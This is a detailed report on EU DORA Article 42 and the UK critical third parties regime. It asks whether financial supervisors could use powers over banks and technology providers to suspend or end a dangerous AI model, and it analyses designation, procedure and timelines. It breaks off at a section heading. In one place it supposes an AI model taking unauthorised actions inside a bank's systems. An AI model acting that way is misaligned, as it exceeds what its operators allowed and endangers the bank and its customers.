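# Powers to order banks and technology providers to suspend or end a critical service, and what they mean for halting a dangerous AI model

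## Why financial supervisors can reach technology providers

Banks, insurers and other financial firms buy much of their computing from outside companies, and a few of those companies serve a large part of the industry. Financial supervisors in the European Union and the United Kingdom now have powers that reach these suppliers, ranging from requesting information to stopping a service as a last resort. Supervisors in both places can make banks stop using a supplier, and the UK authorities can also give orders to the supplier directly.

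Whether financial supervisors could use these powers to halt a dangerous AI model depends first on which companies the powers cover. The EU rules are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. Their UK counterpart, the critical third parties regime, is based on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. Concern about cloud computing (renting computers and software over the internet) was a major reason for both. But DORA's definition of an information and communication technology (ICT) service covers almost any digital or data service that a firm receives on a continuing basis, which easily includes an AI model that a bank uses over the internet.

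### From supervising the bank to overseeing its suppliers

By 2022 banks and insurers did little of their daily work without software. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the legal text of DORA, mentions payments, the settlement of securities trades, algorithmic trading, lending, credit rating and insurance claims among the activities that had gone digital. Firms relied on this technology to cut costs, expand quickly and meet customers' demand for digital services.

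For a long time, supervisors dealt with outside suppliers through the banks that used them. A bank remained responsible for work it outsourced, and supervisors reviewed the contract and the bank's contingency plans. The European Banking Authority (EBA) issued guidelines on outsourcing in 2019, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued guidelines on cloud services in 2021.

Banks often could not hold their suppliers to account, although this approach assumes they can. Large technology companies sell standard services to all kinds of customers. The European Parliament and Council observed that financial firms had trouble negotiating terms that fitted their regulatory duties, and trouble enforcing rights of access and audit even when the contract included them. Many contracts also made it hard for the bank to monitor its supplier's subcontractors.

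Supervising firms one at a time also missed risks that they shared. A bank may pick the most reliable cloud company on the market, and its supervisor may rightly approve. But if several hundred banks make the same choice, the whole sector can fail at once if that company does, and a supervisor cannot see this risk by reviewing any single bank. The EU has roughly 22,000 financial entities (DORA's term for banks, insurers, investment firms, payment firms and other supervised businesses), and national authorities lacked the tools to see how their dependence on the same suppliers added up. The reforms after the 2008 financial crisis had aimed mainly at financial strength, and where rules dealt with technology they often just set a capital requirement, which covers losses after a breakdown but does not get the payment system running again.

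The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system as a whole, came to a similar view. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), it had monitored the risk from shared suppliers since 2017 and from cloud companies in particular since 2018. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a small number of them could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators gained more direct oversight. The government announced its plan in 2022, and Parliament passed the Act in 2023.

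Neither reform reduced the banks' own responsibilities. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA): Oversight of critical third-party providers* (2025), a guide for the companies concerned, describes the new oversight as complementing each financial firm's responsibility for its own technology risk and the supervision of that firm.

### Orders to customers and orders to providers

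An authority that wants to stop a service can order either the customer to stop using it or the provider to stop supplying it. The two orders differ in how quickly the stop spreads and in what the authority needs to enforce them.

An order to the bank is usually easier to enforce than an order to its technology provider. The bank needs its licence, and its supervisor deals with it all the time. The provider may hold no financial licence and do most of its business elsewhere. But if supervisors act through the banks, each bank has to stop using the service separately, and in the EU each one answers to its own competent authority, either a national supervisor or the European Central Bank (ECB). An order to the provider can cut off all its financial customers at once, including those with no workable exit plan (a plan for leaving a supplier without interrupting the bank's own services). It also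 requires legal authority over a company that is not itself a financial firm.

In the EU, binding orders to stop a service go to the provider's customers. Each critical provider has a Lead Overseer, one of three European supervisory authorities: the EBA, ESMA or the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). The Lead Overseer can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations. If the provider withholds information, resists an inspection or fails to report on its follow-up, the Lead Overseer must, after at least 30 days, impose a daily penalty. The penalty can reach 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover and run for up to six months. But a provider can decline to follow a recommendation without incurring this penalty.

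A provider that ignores a recommendation risks losing customers. Under Article 42 of DORA, and only after several earlier steps, a competent authority can require the financial entities it supervises to suspend their use of the service or end the contract. An overseer that wants a service stopped therefore has to rely on the competent authorities to act. The law firm summary Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) wrongly attributes this power to the European authorities.

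The UK authorities can give a critical provider a binding direction. They can also publish a prohibition notice that bars the provider from supplying financial firms, or the firms from using its services.

All of these powers cover only services to the financial sector. The European Supervisory Authorities exclude issues with services to customers outside DORA from their oversight, and the Lead Overseer must minimise disruption to those customers. Before the Lead Overseer issues a recommendation, the provider has 30 days to show how it would affect them. UK oversight also covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. An AI model that every bank in Europe had dropped could therefore go on serving hospitals, software companies and the public, which is a serious limit if the model's danger is not specific to finance.

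### Designation under DORA

The powers over providers apply to a technology company only after an authority has designated it as critical. In the EU, the three European supervisory authorities make this designation jointly. They rely mainly on the register of ICT service contracts that every financial entity must keep. A provider must meet all four criteria set by the law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turned these criteria into a two-step test, in which the authorities first narrow the field using numerical measures and then use their judgement to decide among the remaining companies.

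| Criterion | Step 1: numbers | Step 2: judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic impact if the provider fails on a large scale | The provider serves at least 10% of the firms in some category of financial entity, and those firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets | How hard the loss of the service would hit those firms; whether the provider leans on the same subcontractors |
| Importance of the firms that rely on it | Its customers include one bank of global systemic importance, or three of lesser systemic importance (one is enough if its score exceeds 3,000); and, outside banking, one systemic market infrastructure such as a clearing house, or three other systemic firms | Whether these customers depend on one another |
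| Reliance on it for critical or important functions | No separate number, because the other tests already look at services that support such functions | Whether the service is critical to the firms' activities |
| Difficulty of replacing it | At least 10% of the firms in a category have no alternative with enough capacity, or at least 10% would find it highly difficult to move | Lack of real alternatives, given market share, technical complexity and proprietary technology |

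A provider must meet both parts of the first test. Suppose it supports critical functions at 300 of 2,000 insurers, which is 15% by number. If those 300 are small and hold 6% of all the insurers' assets, the provider fails the test for insurers and qualifies only if it passes in another category.

The Lead Overseer notifies a company that meets the criteria, and the company has six weeks to answer with a reasoned statement. The Lead Overseer may then ask for more information, which is due within 30 days. Once the authorities have designated the company, oversight must begin within a month. These periods add up to about 100 days if each runs in full, but Article 31, which governs the procedure, sets no deadline for the authorities' own assessment in the ordinary yearly cycle. The assessment may use data from the end of the previous year, which matters little for data centres but could matter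 a good deal for a technology that banks are adopting quickly.

A company that is not on the list can also volunteer to be added. It submits a reasoned application, and the authorities must decide within six months. EIOPA gives the fee as EUR 50,000 and describes the procedure as a way to bring a case forward outside the regular cycle. The authorities apply the same criteria to volunteers as to other companies.

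The scheme exempts some suppliers, including financial firms that provide technology to other financial firms, companies that serve only their own group, and companies that work in a single member state for firms active only there. It also exempts providers that central banks already oversee, such as the payment messaging network SWIFT. An extra rule for critical providers from outside the EU also binds the customer, since financial entities may use such a provider only if the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation.

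The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025, ten months after DORA began to apply. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the sequence: they collected the registers, assessed the providers together with the competent authorities, and heard the companies before deciding. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) has 19 names:

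- **Cloud and software:** Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP
- **Data centres:** Equinix and InterXion
- **Telecommunications:** Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange
- **IT services and consulting:** Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services
- **Financial data and systems:** Bloomberg, LSEG Data and Risk, and Fidelity National Information Services

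The list is wide but has gaps. Morgan Lewis pointed out that some providers missing from it arguably meet the four criteria, and that a global outage occurred on the day the list was published. The trade publication A-Team Insight also noted disruptive incidents at companies not on the list.

### Designation in the UK

Under section 312L of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. In forming that opinion, the Treasury must consider how material the services are to essential activities and the number and type of firms the supplier serves, but the test sets no percentages. The Treasury, a government department, makes the decision, whereas in the EU the supervisors do.

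The designation process normally starts with a recommendation from the three UK regulators, which are the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the separate Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Treasury can also act without a recommendation. It must consult the regulators and the company, and it usually gives the company three months to make written representations. It generally decides within another three months, so it expects a case to take about six months from the recommendation, though it says a case may go faster or slower. The Treasury then designates the company by regulations, which need no debate or vote in Parliament and can take effect the day after it makes them.

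The six months are the Treasury's estimate and the three months for representations are usual practice, so the government could shorten both in an emergency as long as it still consulted the company properly. The EU authorities have less flexibility because the law sets the six weeks for a reply.

The UK regulators' rules came into force on 1 January 2025, but the first designations did not take effect until 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names four companies, which belong to Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury designated the same legal entities as the EU for the first three, but for Oracle it chose the UK company and the EU chose the Dutch one. UK and EU regulators had signed a memorandum of understanding in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight.

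### Where AI developers stand

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the EU's 19 providers or the first four companies the UK designated. Google, which also trains AI models, is on both lists, but through its cloud company.

That may change in the EU. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported that officials discussing the implementation of DORA at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the three authorities' joint oversight work, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework. The officials set no timetable and announced no designation. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reported that direct oversight could come eventually.

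The forecast is plausible. A leading developer probably has a global bank among its customers already. The 10% thresholds are harder to meet, because only services that support critical or important functions count towards them. A model that screens payments for fraud may add a lot, but helping staff draft memos adds nothing. A developer's best argument would be that its model is substitutable, since several companies sell comparable ones. But a bank that has built and tested its systems around one model may find it slow and costly to switch. The ECB already treats this dependence as a concern and, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*, has advised financial firms to map their reliance on AI and cloud suppliers and to prepare fallbacks across several of them.

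Many banks get a model through a cloud company or inside another firm's software, not directly from its developer. The developer can still be designated under DORA, which counts indirect reliance through subcontractors, and the European Commission expects the authorities to assess subcontractors and designate them where the criteria apply. Supervisors already have some indirect reach, because a Lead Overseer can raise a model's risks with the critical cloud provider that resells it. DORA specifically allows the Lead Overseer to recommend against a new subcontract with a company outside the EU, if the subcontract concerns critical or important functions and poses a clear and serious risk to financial stability or to financial entities. That wording fits a planned deal better than a model that hundreds of banks already use.

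No such indirect route exists for a developer that sells to banks directly. Until the authorities designate the developer, it has no Lead Overseer and receives no recommendations, so there is no basis for an Article 42 order to its customers.

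## Article 42 of DORA, from recommendation to order

Once a provider has a Lead Overseer, the process for stopping one of its services begins with a recommendation. Article 42 of DORA sets out the next steps. The provider accepts or refuses the recommendation, and the competent authorities tell the banks they supervise about the risk that prompted it. If an authority thinks a bank has done too little about that risk, it must warn the bank. The authority can order the bank to suspend its use of the service or, where necessary, end the contract only after giving this warning.

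The order therefore depends on the bank's failures, although most of the criteria for issuing it concern those of the provider. This mismatch causes much of the uncertainty about Article 42.

### What the Lead Overseer can recommend

The Lead Overseer normally makes recommendations after an investigation or inspection. It works with a joint examination team that includes staff from the three European authorities and from the competent authorities whose firms use the provider. It must adopt its recommendations within three months of finishing the investigation or inspection, after consulting the Oversight Forum, a committee that includes the heads of the European authorities and a senior supervisor from each member state. The recommendations then go immediately to the provider and to the competent authorities of its customers.

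A recommendation can cover the subjects listed in Article 33, which include the security and continuity of the service, the provider's risk management and governance, its incident reporting, its testing and audits, and the tools that let customers move their data elsewhere. Under Article 35, for example, the Lead Overseer can recommend how the provider should roll out patches and encryption, or ask it to change contract terms that would make it a single point of failure.

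The list would cover several problems with an AI model. The Lead Overseer could recommend that a developer test a model again after an update, or fix a flaw that exposes one bank's data to outsiders. It could probably also recommend withdrawing one version of a model from financial customers, since the examples in Article 35 are not exhaustive. But the Lead Overseer's task is to assess how the provider manages the technology risk it poses to financial entities. That risk would clearly include a model taking unauthorised actions inside a bank's systems, but it would be much harder to include a model whose main danger was that it could help someone build a weapon, even if every bank in Europe used it.

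### The provider's answer

Within 60 calendar days, the provider must either tell the Lead Overseer that it intends to follow the recommendation or give a reasoned explanation for not doing so. Either response meets the provider's obligation under Article 42 at this stage. The Lead Overseer immediately passes the response to the competent authorities.

The Lead Overseer must publicly name the provider and describe the type and nature of its non-compliance if the provider gives no answer or an insufficient explanation. An exception applies if publication would disproportionately damage the parties or could seriously endanger financial markets or financial stability. This exception could matter a good deal for a widely used AI model, because a notice about an unrepaired security flaw might help attackers.

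As worded, paragraph 2 applies this sanction only to a provider that does not answer or gives an insufficient explanation, so one that promises to follow a recommendation and then does little escapes it. The Lead Overseer can still demand a report on what the provider has done and must send it to the competent authorities, which can take the case further with the banks.

### The warning to the bank

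Under paragraph 3, the competent authorities, which are the banks' own supervisors, must first inform the financial entities concerned of the risks identified in the recommendation. Those entities must then take the risks into account when they manage their technology suppliers, whether or not the provider has agreed to act. A bank might respond by taking a model off sensitive work, adding human checks, or preparing a second supplier.

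Paragraph 4 requires a competent authority to formally notify a bank if it concludes that the bank has ignored the specific risks or has not addressed them sufficiently. The notice must say that the authority may take a decision within 60 calendar days of the bank's receiving it, "in the absence of appropriate contractual arrangements aiming to address such risks". The authority can choose whether to follow the notice with an order.

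The reference to contracts is awkward for banks that buy standard services from much larger companies, because the provider may have refused to grant the necessary clause. However, the wording requires only arrangements that aim to address the risk. A bank could argue that it meets this test once the developer agrees to repair a flaw by a fixed date, even though the flaw remains. Its supervisor might well reply that a promise is not an appropriate arrangement for a model that is already approving payments.

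Before deciding, the competent authority may also consult the authority that supervises the provider under Directive (EU) 2022/2555, the EU's general cybersecurity law. Cloud companies fall under both that directive and DORA, and consultation lets their supervisors avoid making conflicting demands. Because it is voluntary, it need not delay an order.

### Whether a refusal is enough

On the wording of Article 42, a provider's refusal to fix a risk is never enough by itself to justify a notification or an order to a bank. Suppose two banks use a model whose developer refuses to fix a flaw that lets outsiders manipulate its output. The first bank has confined the model to drafting internal documents, which staff check. The second lets it approve payments and has changed nothing since its supervisor told it about the risk. The second bank can receive a notification and then an order because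 it has failed to address the risk, while the first has given its supervisor no ground for either.

Under the final law, an authority can issue an order only after it has notified the bank, and the notification requires a finding about the bank. The provider's conduct can guide the authority's discretion but cannot replace that finding. There is still a reasonable argument that the legislators saw the order largely as an answer to a stubborn provider, because the authority must weigh the provider's non-compliance when it decides on an order, and a suspension lasts until the risks in the recommendation have been addressed. The law firm Freshfields read the 2020 proposal for DORA this way, although that proposal had no notification step. It expected the power over customers to make up for the lack of direct enforcement against providers, and thought it could be a powerful means of getting them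 to comply.

The distinction matters less when customers cannot work around the flaw. Every bank that keeps using the service for important work then arguably fails to address the risk sufficiently, and its supervisor can make that finding. In practice, the provider's refusal would decide the outcome, although each authority would still have to notify each bank. This could easily happen with AI models, because a bank usually cannot retrain a model that it reaches over the internet and can only limit what the model does. To justify a notification, the supervisor would have to explain why those limits fall short, which is a different task from proving that the model is flawed.

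Paragraph 6 refers to risks that remain open, whether the provider refused to deal with them or promised to and did not. A bank that relied on such a promise and took no precautions of its own could therefore also receive an order.

### Suspension, termination and "last resort"

The authority's order is a decision "requiring financial entities" either to suspend their use of the service temporarily, until the risks identified in the recommendation have been addressed, or, where necessary, to terminate the contract. The provider can keep the service available without breaching the order, but paragraph 9 obliges it to cooperate fully with customers who are suspending or leaving.

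Article 42 also gives the provider no hearing before the order, even though the provider may lose more from it than the bank does. The provider can object earlier, while the Lead Overseer is preparing the recommendation and during the 60-day response period.

Either kind of order can be partial. Paragraph 6 applies to "a service", so an authority could cut off one AI model on a cloud platform without affecting the bank's data storage there. It could also stop the bank from using the model for fraud screening but let staff keep using it to search internal documents. The paragraph covers the "use or deployment" of a service, which seems to allow an order that stops new installations while existing ones continue. Partial orders are far more usable than a complete ban, since few large banks could leave a major cloud company altogether.

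Suspension leaves the contract in place, and the bank can resume using the service once the risk has passed. Article 42 does not specify who decides that the risk is gone. Presumably the competent authority does, because it issued the order and is expected under DORA to assess the measures the provider has taken. Termination ends the contract, so a bank that later wanted the service back would need a new one. This helps explain why the legislators reserved termination for cases "where necessary".

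DORA does not define "last resort". In its ordinary sense, the term means that an authority should have tried milder measures or have good reason to think they would fail. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) envisage one such measure, which is to require banks to take additional steps against the risks identified in a recommendation. Authorities also have general powers under Article 50. But paragraph 6 requires only the notification before an order. An authority facing a serious risk could reasonably argue that it need not try every milder measure first, and a bank that disagreed could argue that the order was disproportionate. The European Supervisory Authorities' 2025 oversight guide has no legal effect, so it cannot settle the point.

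### What the authority must weigh

Before issuing an order, the competent authority must consider the type and size of the risk that the provider has left unaddressed, and how serious the non-compliance is. Paragraph 8 of the European Union regulation sets six criteria for this assessment:

- how grave the non-compliance is and how long it has lasted;
- whether it has exposed serious weaknesses in the provider's procedures, management systems, risk management or internal controls;
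- whether it made a financial crime easier, led to one or is otherwise to blame for one;
- whether the provider acted intentionally or negligently;
- whether suspending or ending the service would put the continuity of the bank's business at risk, despite the bank's efforts to avoid disruption;
- the opinion of the cybersecurity authority, if the competent authority asked for one.

The first four criteria concern the provider's record and would suit a company that has neglected its security for years. They fit less well when a developer has behaved responsibly but its newest model is still dangerous. The authority could then rely on the size of the remaining risk, which it must always consider, but most of the specific criteria would count against an order. None of the specific criteria mentions harm to people outside the financial system.

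Under the criterion on business continuity, the more a bank depends on a service, the stronger its case against an order, because the order would do it more harm. Yet heavy dependence is also the reason for designating the provider as critical. A supervisor may find it easy to justify cutting off a model that a bank hardly needs but hard to justify cutting off one that runs its payments, even if the second model is more dangerous. Partial suspension and gradual withdrawal are two ways around this difficulty.

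DORA requires the authority to give financial entities the time they need to adjust their contracts and carry out their exit plans, so that the order does not damage their resilience. Paragraph 8 sets no upper limit on this period and has no exception for urgent cases. An authority that wants the service stopped within days would have to argue that the bank needs very little time, which is plausible if the bank has a tested fallback but hard to defend otherwise.

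The authorities apply the criteria, and may hold the consultation, once they have received the provider's report on its remedies. A provider might therefore try to gain time by withholding the report, but the Lead Overseer can sanction it for doing so.

### What the Lead Overseer can enforce itself

The Lead Overseer's daily penalty covers obstruction and missing reports, but not a refusal to follow a recommendation. Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of EUR 36.5 billion a year, or EUR 100 million a day. At the maximum rate of 1% of daily turnover, the penalty would be EUR 1 million a day and about EUR 182 million over the full six months, or roughly 0.5% of annual turnover. That is a large sum, but a company could choose to pay it if it thought handing over the documents would cost more.

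The Lead Overseer sets the amount of the penalty according to how serious the non-compliance is, how long it has lasted, whether it is intentional, and how far the provider has cooperated. The provider has a right to be heard before the penalty is imposed. The Lead Overseer must publish each penalty unless doing so would seriously endanger financial markets or cause disproportionate damage.

A provider may decline to answer a simple request for information, but any answer it gives must not be incorrect or misleading. To compel an answer, the Lead Overseer must adopt a formal decision, which the provider can challenge before the European authorities' Board of Appeal and then the Court of Justice of the European Union. The duty to report on remedies is also limited, because a provider that accurately reports that it has done nothing has met that duty, and the penalty cannot force it to do more.

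The Lead Overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the host country's authorities do not object. This is a considerable gap for an AI developer whose staff and computers are mostly in the United States. If the Lead Overseer cannot inspect abroad, it relies on the facts and documents it has, and it must consider the consequences of the missing inspection in its recommendations. A provider that keeps inspectors out may therefore receive a more demanding recommendation.

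Under Article 39(7), when a provider opposes an inspection that the Lead Overseer has ordered by decision, the Lead Overseer must inform it of the consequences, including that competent authorities may require their financial entities to end their contracts with it. The provision probably requires only a warning, and banks can be ordered to terminate only under the conditions in Article 42, which include a recommendation and a notification to the bank. Read alone, Article 39(7) could also mean that obstruction leads straight to termination, with no need for a recommendation. Even on the narrower reading, the warning has some force because the provider learns early that it could lose its financial customers.

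### Who can block an order and who can press for one

Each competent authority can bind only the entities it supervises, so stopping a service across the EU would take many similar decisions at about the same time. DORA has several rules to coordinate these decisions, but they are better suited to preventing a hasty order than to producing a joint one.

Under Article 33(5), once the Lead Overseer has adopted its yearly oversight plan for a provider, competent authorities may take measures concerning that provider "only in agreement with the Lead Overseer". The purpose, according to Recital 93, is to avoid duplication. Competent authorities should rely on the Lead Overseer's assessment of the provider's risks instead of monitoring them individually, and should agree any measures with it in advance.

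It is unclear whether this gives the Lead Overseer a veto over orders to banks. An order to stop using a provider's service plainly concerns that provider, and the recital refers to "any measures". But the order is addressed to a bank, and paragraph 9 requires the authority only to notify the Oversight Forum and the network of Lead Overseers of its decision. Recitals also help to interpret EU law but do not create obligations. Article 33(5) is worded broadly enough that a careful supervisor would obtain the Lead Overseer's agreement before acting. Without that agreement, the bank would have an obvious argument for annulling the order.

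The Lead Overseer has much less power to bring about an order. Paragraph 7 allows it to send the competent authorities non-binding, non-public opinions after consulting the Oversight Forum. It may do so only if a provider has refused a recommendation because it prefers a different approach, that approach could harm a large number of financial entities or a significant part of the sector, and the authorities' individual warnings have not led to consistent action against the risk.

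Paragraph 7 would apply fairly well to a widely used AI model whose developer disputes that it is dangerous. The Lead Overseer could tell every competent authority that it thinks banks should stop using the model. Each authority would then decide for itself, and one that disagreed could let its banks keep using it. In practice the opinion would carry weight, because the same national supervisors sit on the Oversight Forum and help staff the examination teams. The largest euro area banks would also require less coordination, because the ECB is the competent authority for all of them.

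### How the power changed between 2020 and 2022

The European Commission's original DORA proposal, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), already allowed competent authorities to require financial entities to suspend a service or end a contract, in part or completely. Its wording was nearly the same as the final law's, and it also required authorities to get the Lead Overseer's agreement. The final law differs mainly in the procedure around the power.

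| | Proposal, 2020 | Final law, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's answer | Within 30 days, stating whether it will follow the recommendation | Within 60 days, with reasons if it refuses |
| Public naming after a refusal | None | Required if the provider does not answer or its explanation is insufficient, with exceptions |
| Notification to the bank | None | Required before an order |
| Threshold for an order | No special threshold | Last resort |
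| Criteria | Four, all about the provider's conduct | Six, with business continuity and the cybersecurity authority's opinion added |
| Time for the bank to leave | No provision | As long as the bank needs to adjust contracts and carry out its exit plan |
| Provider's duty to help departing customers | None specific to an order | Full cooperation |
| Opinions to competent authorities | None | Non-binding and non-public |
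| Penalty for obstructing oversight | Optional, at a fixed 1% of average daily turnover | Mandatory after at least 30 days, at up to 1% |

Under the proposal, an authority could have acted as soon as a provider left a risk unaddressed, without finding any fault in the bank, so a provider's refusal might have been enough. The wording on inspections changed in a similar direction. The European Commission had described competent authorities as able "to terminate the contractual arrangements" with a provider that resisted, suggesting that they could end the contracts themselves. The final Article 39(7) makes clear that they would require the financial entities to do so.

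The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 24 November 2021 (IEU Monitoring, 2022). It already included the "last resort" wording, the longer period for the provider's answer, public naming and the notification to the bank. It set the period after the notification at 60 working days, which the final law shortened to 60 calendar days. It did not yet include the criterion on business continuity or the time for exit plans. Negotiations with the European Parliament began in January 2022 and produced a provisional agreement on 10 May.

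Financial firms had good reason to want these changes, because the proposal would have let a supervisor order a bank to stop using a service without first giving it a warning or any guaranteed time to prepare. Freshfields had warned that banks might find it difficult to replace such a service. Two days after the agreement, AFME (2022), an association of firms active in European financial markets, welcomed the new text on a safe transition to other providers and the limits on what it called the "automatic termination" of contracts with critical providers. "Automatic" was an overstatement, because the proposal left termination to the authorities' discretion.

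The additions made the power safer for banks but harder to use quickly. That was probably sensible for the ordinary case of a cloud company with weak controls, because a sudden order could cause the kind of outage that DORA is meant to prevent. It looks less sensible for a service that does harm every day it runs, but the legislators chose the same procedure for both cases.

### Whether an order would become public

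Competent authorities could not use Article 42(6) until the European authorities designated the first critical providers in November 2025. An order by December 2026 would have required an investigation, a recommendation and a notification to the bank, all within about a year of those designations.

An authority could have issued an order since then without the public knowing. Article 42 requires the competent authority to notify other supervisors of its decision, but not to publish it. DORA does expect authorities, at least in principle, to publish the administrative penalties they impose. That may well not apply to an order to stop using a service, which is more a precaution against a risk than a punishment. The bank might not disclose the order either, particularly if it covered only part of a service and customers noticed no difference.

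Outsiders are more likely to see the earlier stages of a case. A public notice that a named provider had refused a recommendation without sufficient reasons would be a clear sign that an order might follow. A published penalty for obstructing an inspection would be a less direct sign. Neither would appear if the provider had promised to cooperate and then fallen short, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that supervisors have not used the power.

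## How many days Article 42 takes

If everyone uses the full time allowed, a competent authority can issue an Article 42 order about 148 days after a critical provider receives the Lead Overseer's final recommendation. This excludes the inspection that usually comes before the recommendation and the time a bank gets to leave the service after the order. An authority could act sooner, but how much sooner depends on two unclear passages in the article.

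Only part of the timetable is law. DORA gives the provider 60 days to reply, and another 60-day period follows the warning that the authority sends the bank. The deadlines for the steps in between appear only in joint guidelines, which the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs, 2024) issued to organise their work with the competent authorities. An authority must make every effort to comply with these guidelines but may depart from them if it gives its reasons.

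### The ordinary timetable

Under Guideline 11, the Lead Overseer should share the provider's reply with the competent authorities within 10 working days, or 14 calendar days if there is no public holiday. An authority that then wants to warn a bank should tell the Lead Overseer before it does so. Guideline 12 gives the Lead Overseer another 10 working days to assess how an order might affect the provider. The authority must consider this assessment but need not follow it. The sum is:

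60 (reply) + 14 (passing it on) + 14 (impact assessment) + 60 (after the warning) = 148 days

The table applies these periods to an imaginary case in 2027 in which the ESAs have already designated the provider, the inspection takes four weeks, and each authority acts on the first day it can.

| Date in 2027 | Day | Step | Source of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | −133 | Lead Overseer tells the competent authorities who will inspect | Guidelines: at least three weeks ahead |
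| 15 February | −112 | Inspection begins | None |
| 12 March | −87 | Inspection ends | None |
| 26 April | −42 | Provider receives the draft recommendation and has until 26 May to comment | DORA: 30 calendar days |
| 7 June | 0 | Provider receives the final recommendation | DORA: adoption within three months of the inspection's end |
| 6 August | 60 | Provider's reply is due | DORA: 60 calendar days |
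| 20 August | 74 | Competent authorities have the reply | Guidelines: 10 working days |
| 3 September | 88 | Lead Overseer finishes its impact assessment, and the bank receives the formal warning | Guidelines: 10 working days |
| 2 November | 148 | The 60 days after the warning end | DORA: 60 calendar days |

The case takes 281 days, or a little over nine months, from the first notice to the last date. Four weeks is probably optimistic for the inspection because, according to the ESAs' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025), the inspectors also have to write a report, let the provider check it, put it through a quality review and discuss the main findings at a closing meeting. The provider's 30 days to comment fall within the Lead Overseer's three months to adopt its recommendation, so they need not lengthen the case.

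The process could take fewer or more than 148 days. Article 42 requires the Lead Overseer to transmit the provider's reply "immediately", and a guideline cannot relax that duty, so this step should take less than the 14 days allotted to it. Other steps have no deadline. The Lead Overseer can take as long as it needs to decide whether a provider's reasons for refusing are good enough, because the 10 working days in Guideline 11 start only once it has decided. An authority also has no time limit for concluding that a bank has done too little.

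A cooperative provider can make the process much longer. The ESAs expect to allow three to six months for simple repairs and up to one or two years for complex ones. Suppose the provider promises a repair within six months of the recommendation but fails to deliver it. If the authority waits for the deadline to pass before starting the remaining steps, the order comes after about 183 + 14 + 14 + 60 = 271 days. With a two-year repair period, the total is 818 days. Authorities do not have to wait this long, but an order is harder to describe as a last resort while a credible repair is under way.

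### What an urgent case can save

The guidelines allow faster action in urgent cases. Under Guideline 2.1, the Lead Overseer, in consultation with the relevant authorities, can shorten any of the guidelines' own time limits when prompt action is needed, but it must record its reasons. For an urgent inspection, it need not give the authorities three weeks' notice. An authority can also tell the Lead Overseer that it intends to adopt an "urgent decision", and the impact assessment must then follow "with the shortest possible delay".

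The Lead Overseer may also save time before the recommendation. It can inspect without notice in an emergency, or when notice would defeat the purpose. It might not need to inspect at all, because the ESAs treat inspections as one possible basis for a recommendation, alongside documents and regular monitoring. For an AI model with a well-documented flaw, the developer's answers to a formal request for information might be enough for a recommendation.

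None of these provisions can change a period that DORA itself sets. The provider keeps its 30 days to comment on the draft and its 60 days to answer the final recommendation. It can reply early, but has no reason to if it opposes the recommendation. If the Lead Overseer takes one day to pass on the reply and one day for its assessment, the total is 60 + 1 + 1 + 60 = 122 days. The urgency provisions together therefore save only 26 of the 148 days, whereas a UK direction to a provider can take effect immediately.

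### Sixty days to wait or sixty days to act

A larger time saving is possible if the authority does not have to wait 60 days after warning the bank. Paragraph 4 of Article 42, reproduced in full in Springlex's *Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022), provides for a decision "within 60 calendar days of the receipt of such notification" if the bank lacks appropriate contractual arrangements. This could mean that the authority must wait 60 days before acting, or that it must act before the 60 days end.

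The word "within" favours the second meaning, because it normally sets a deadline. Paragraph 1 uses the same word for the provider's reply, and a provider can answer on the second day. On this reading, the authority could issue its order a few days after the warning, and would have to send a new warning if it had not decided by day 60.

The reference to contractual arrangements supports the opposite reading. A bank needs time to negotiate them, and 60 days is short for changing a contract with a large technology company. If the authority could act on day 5, the warning would give most banks no real chance to avoid the order. A power that expired after 60 days would also work poorly as a last resort, because the authority would be under pressure to act while the bank was still negotiating.

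The provision's history gives this second argument some support. In *European Commission proposal for a regulation on digital operational resilience*, its position paper on the original proposal, the banking association AFME asked for orders to be a last resort and for sufficient time. Legislators then added the warning, but they also added time for exit plans. That time would give a bank some protection even if the order came early, which makes a compulsory wait less necessary.

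The guidelines do not settle the matter. Guideline 12 describes a warning that a decision may follow "if the financial entity does not adopt appropriate contractual arrangements", but does not mention the 60 days. That wording suggests that the bank gets a chance to act first. The same guideline provides for urgent decisions, which would be a strange name for orders that had to wait another two months, although the urgency may only be meant to speed up the impact assessment. Published commentary is little help either. The ESAs' 2025 guide and the law firm Arendt's summary, *ESAs release guide on DORA oversight of critical third-party providers*, both mention the power to suspend or terminate without explaining the period.

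The latest-date reading fits the wording better, but the waiting-period reading is closer to the purpose of the warning. A court might combine them and allow an early order once it was clear that the bank could not or would not make suitable arrangements. If a bank replied after a week that the developer had refused any change to the contract and that the bank intended to keep using the model, the authority would gain little by waiting another 53 days. If the bank were still negotiating in good faith, an early order would be much easier to challenge, and most supervisors would probably wait unless the harm from waiting was obvious.

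### Whether the authority must wait for the provider

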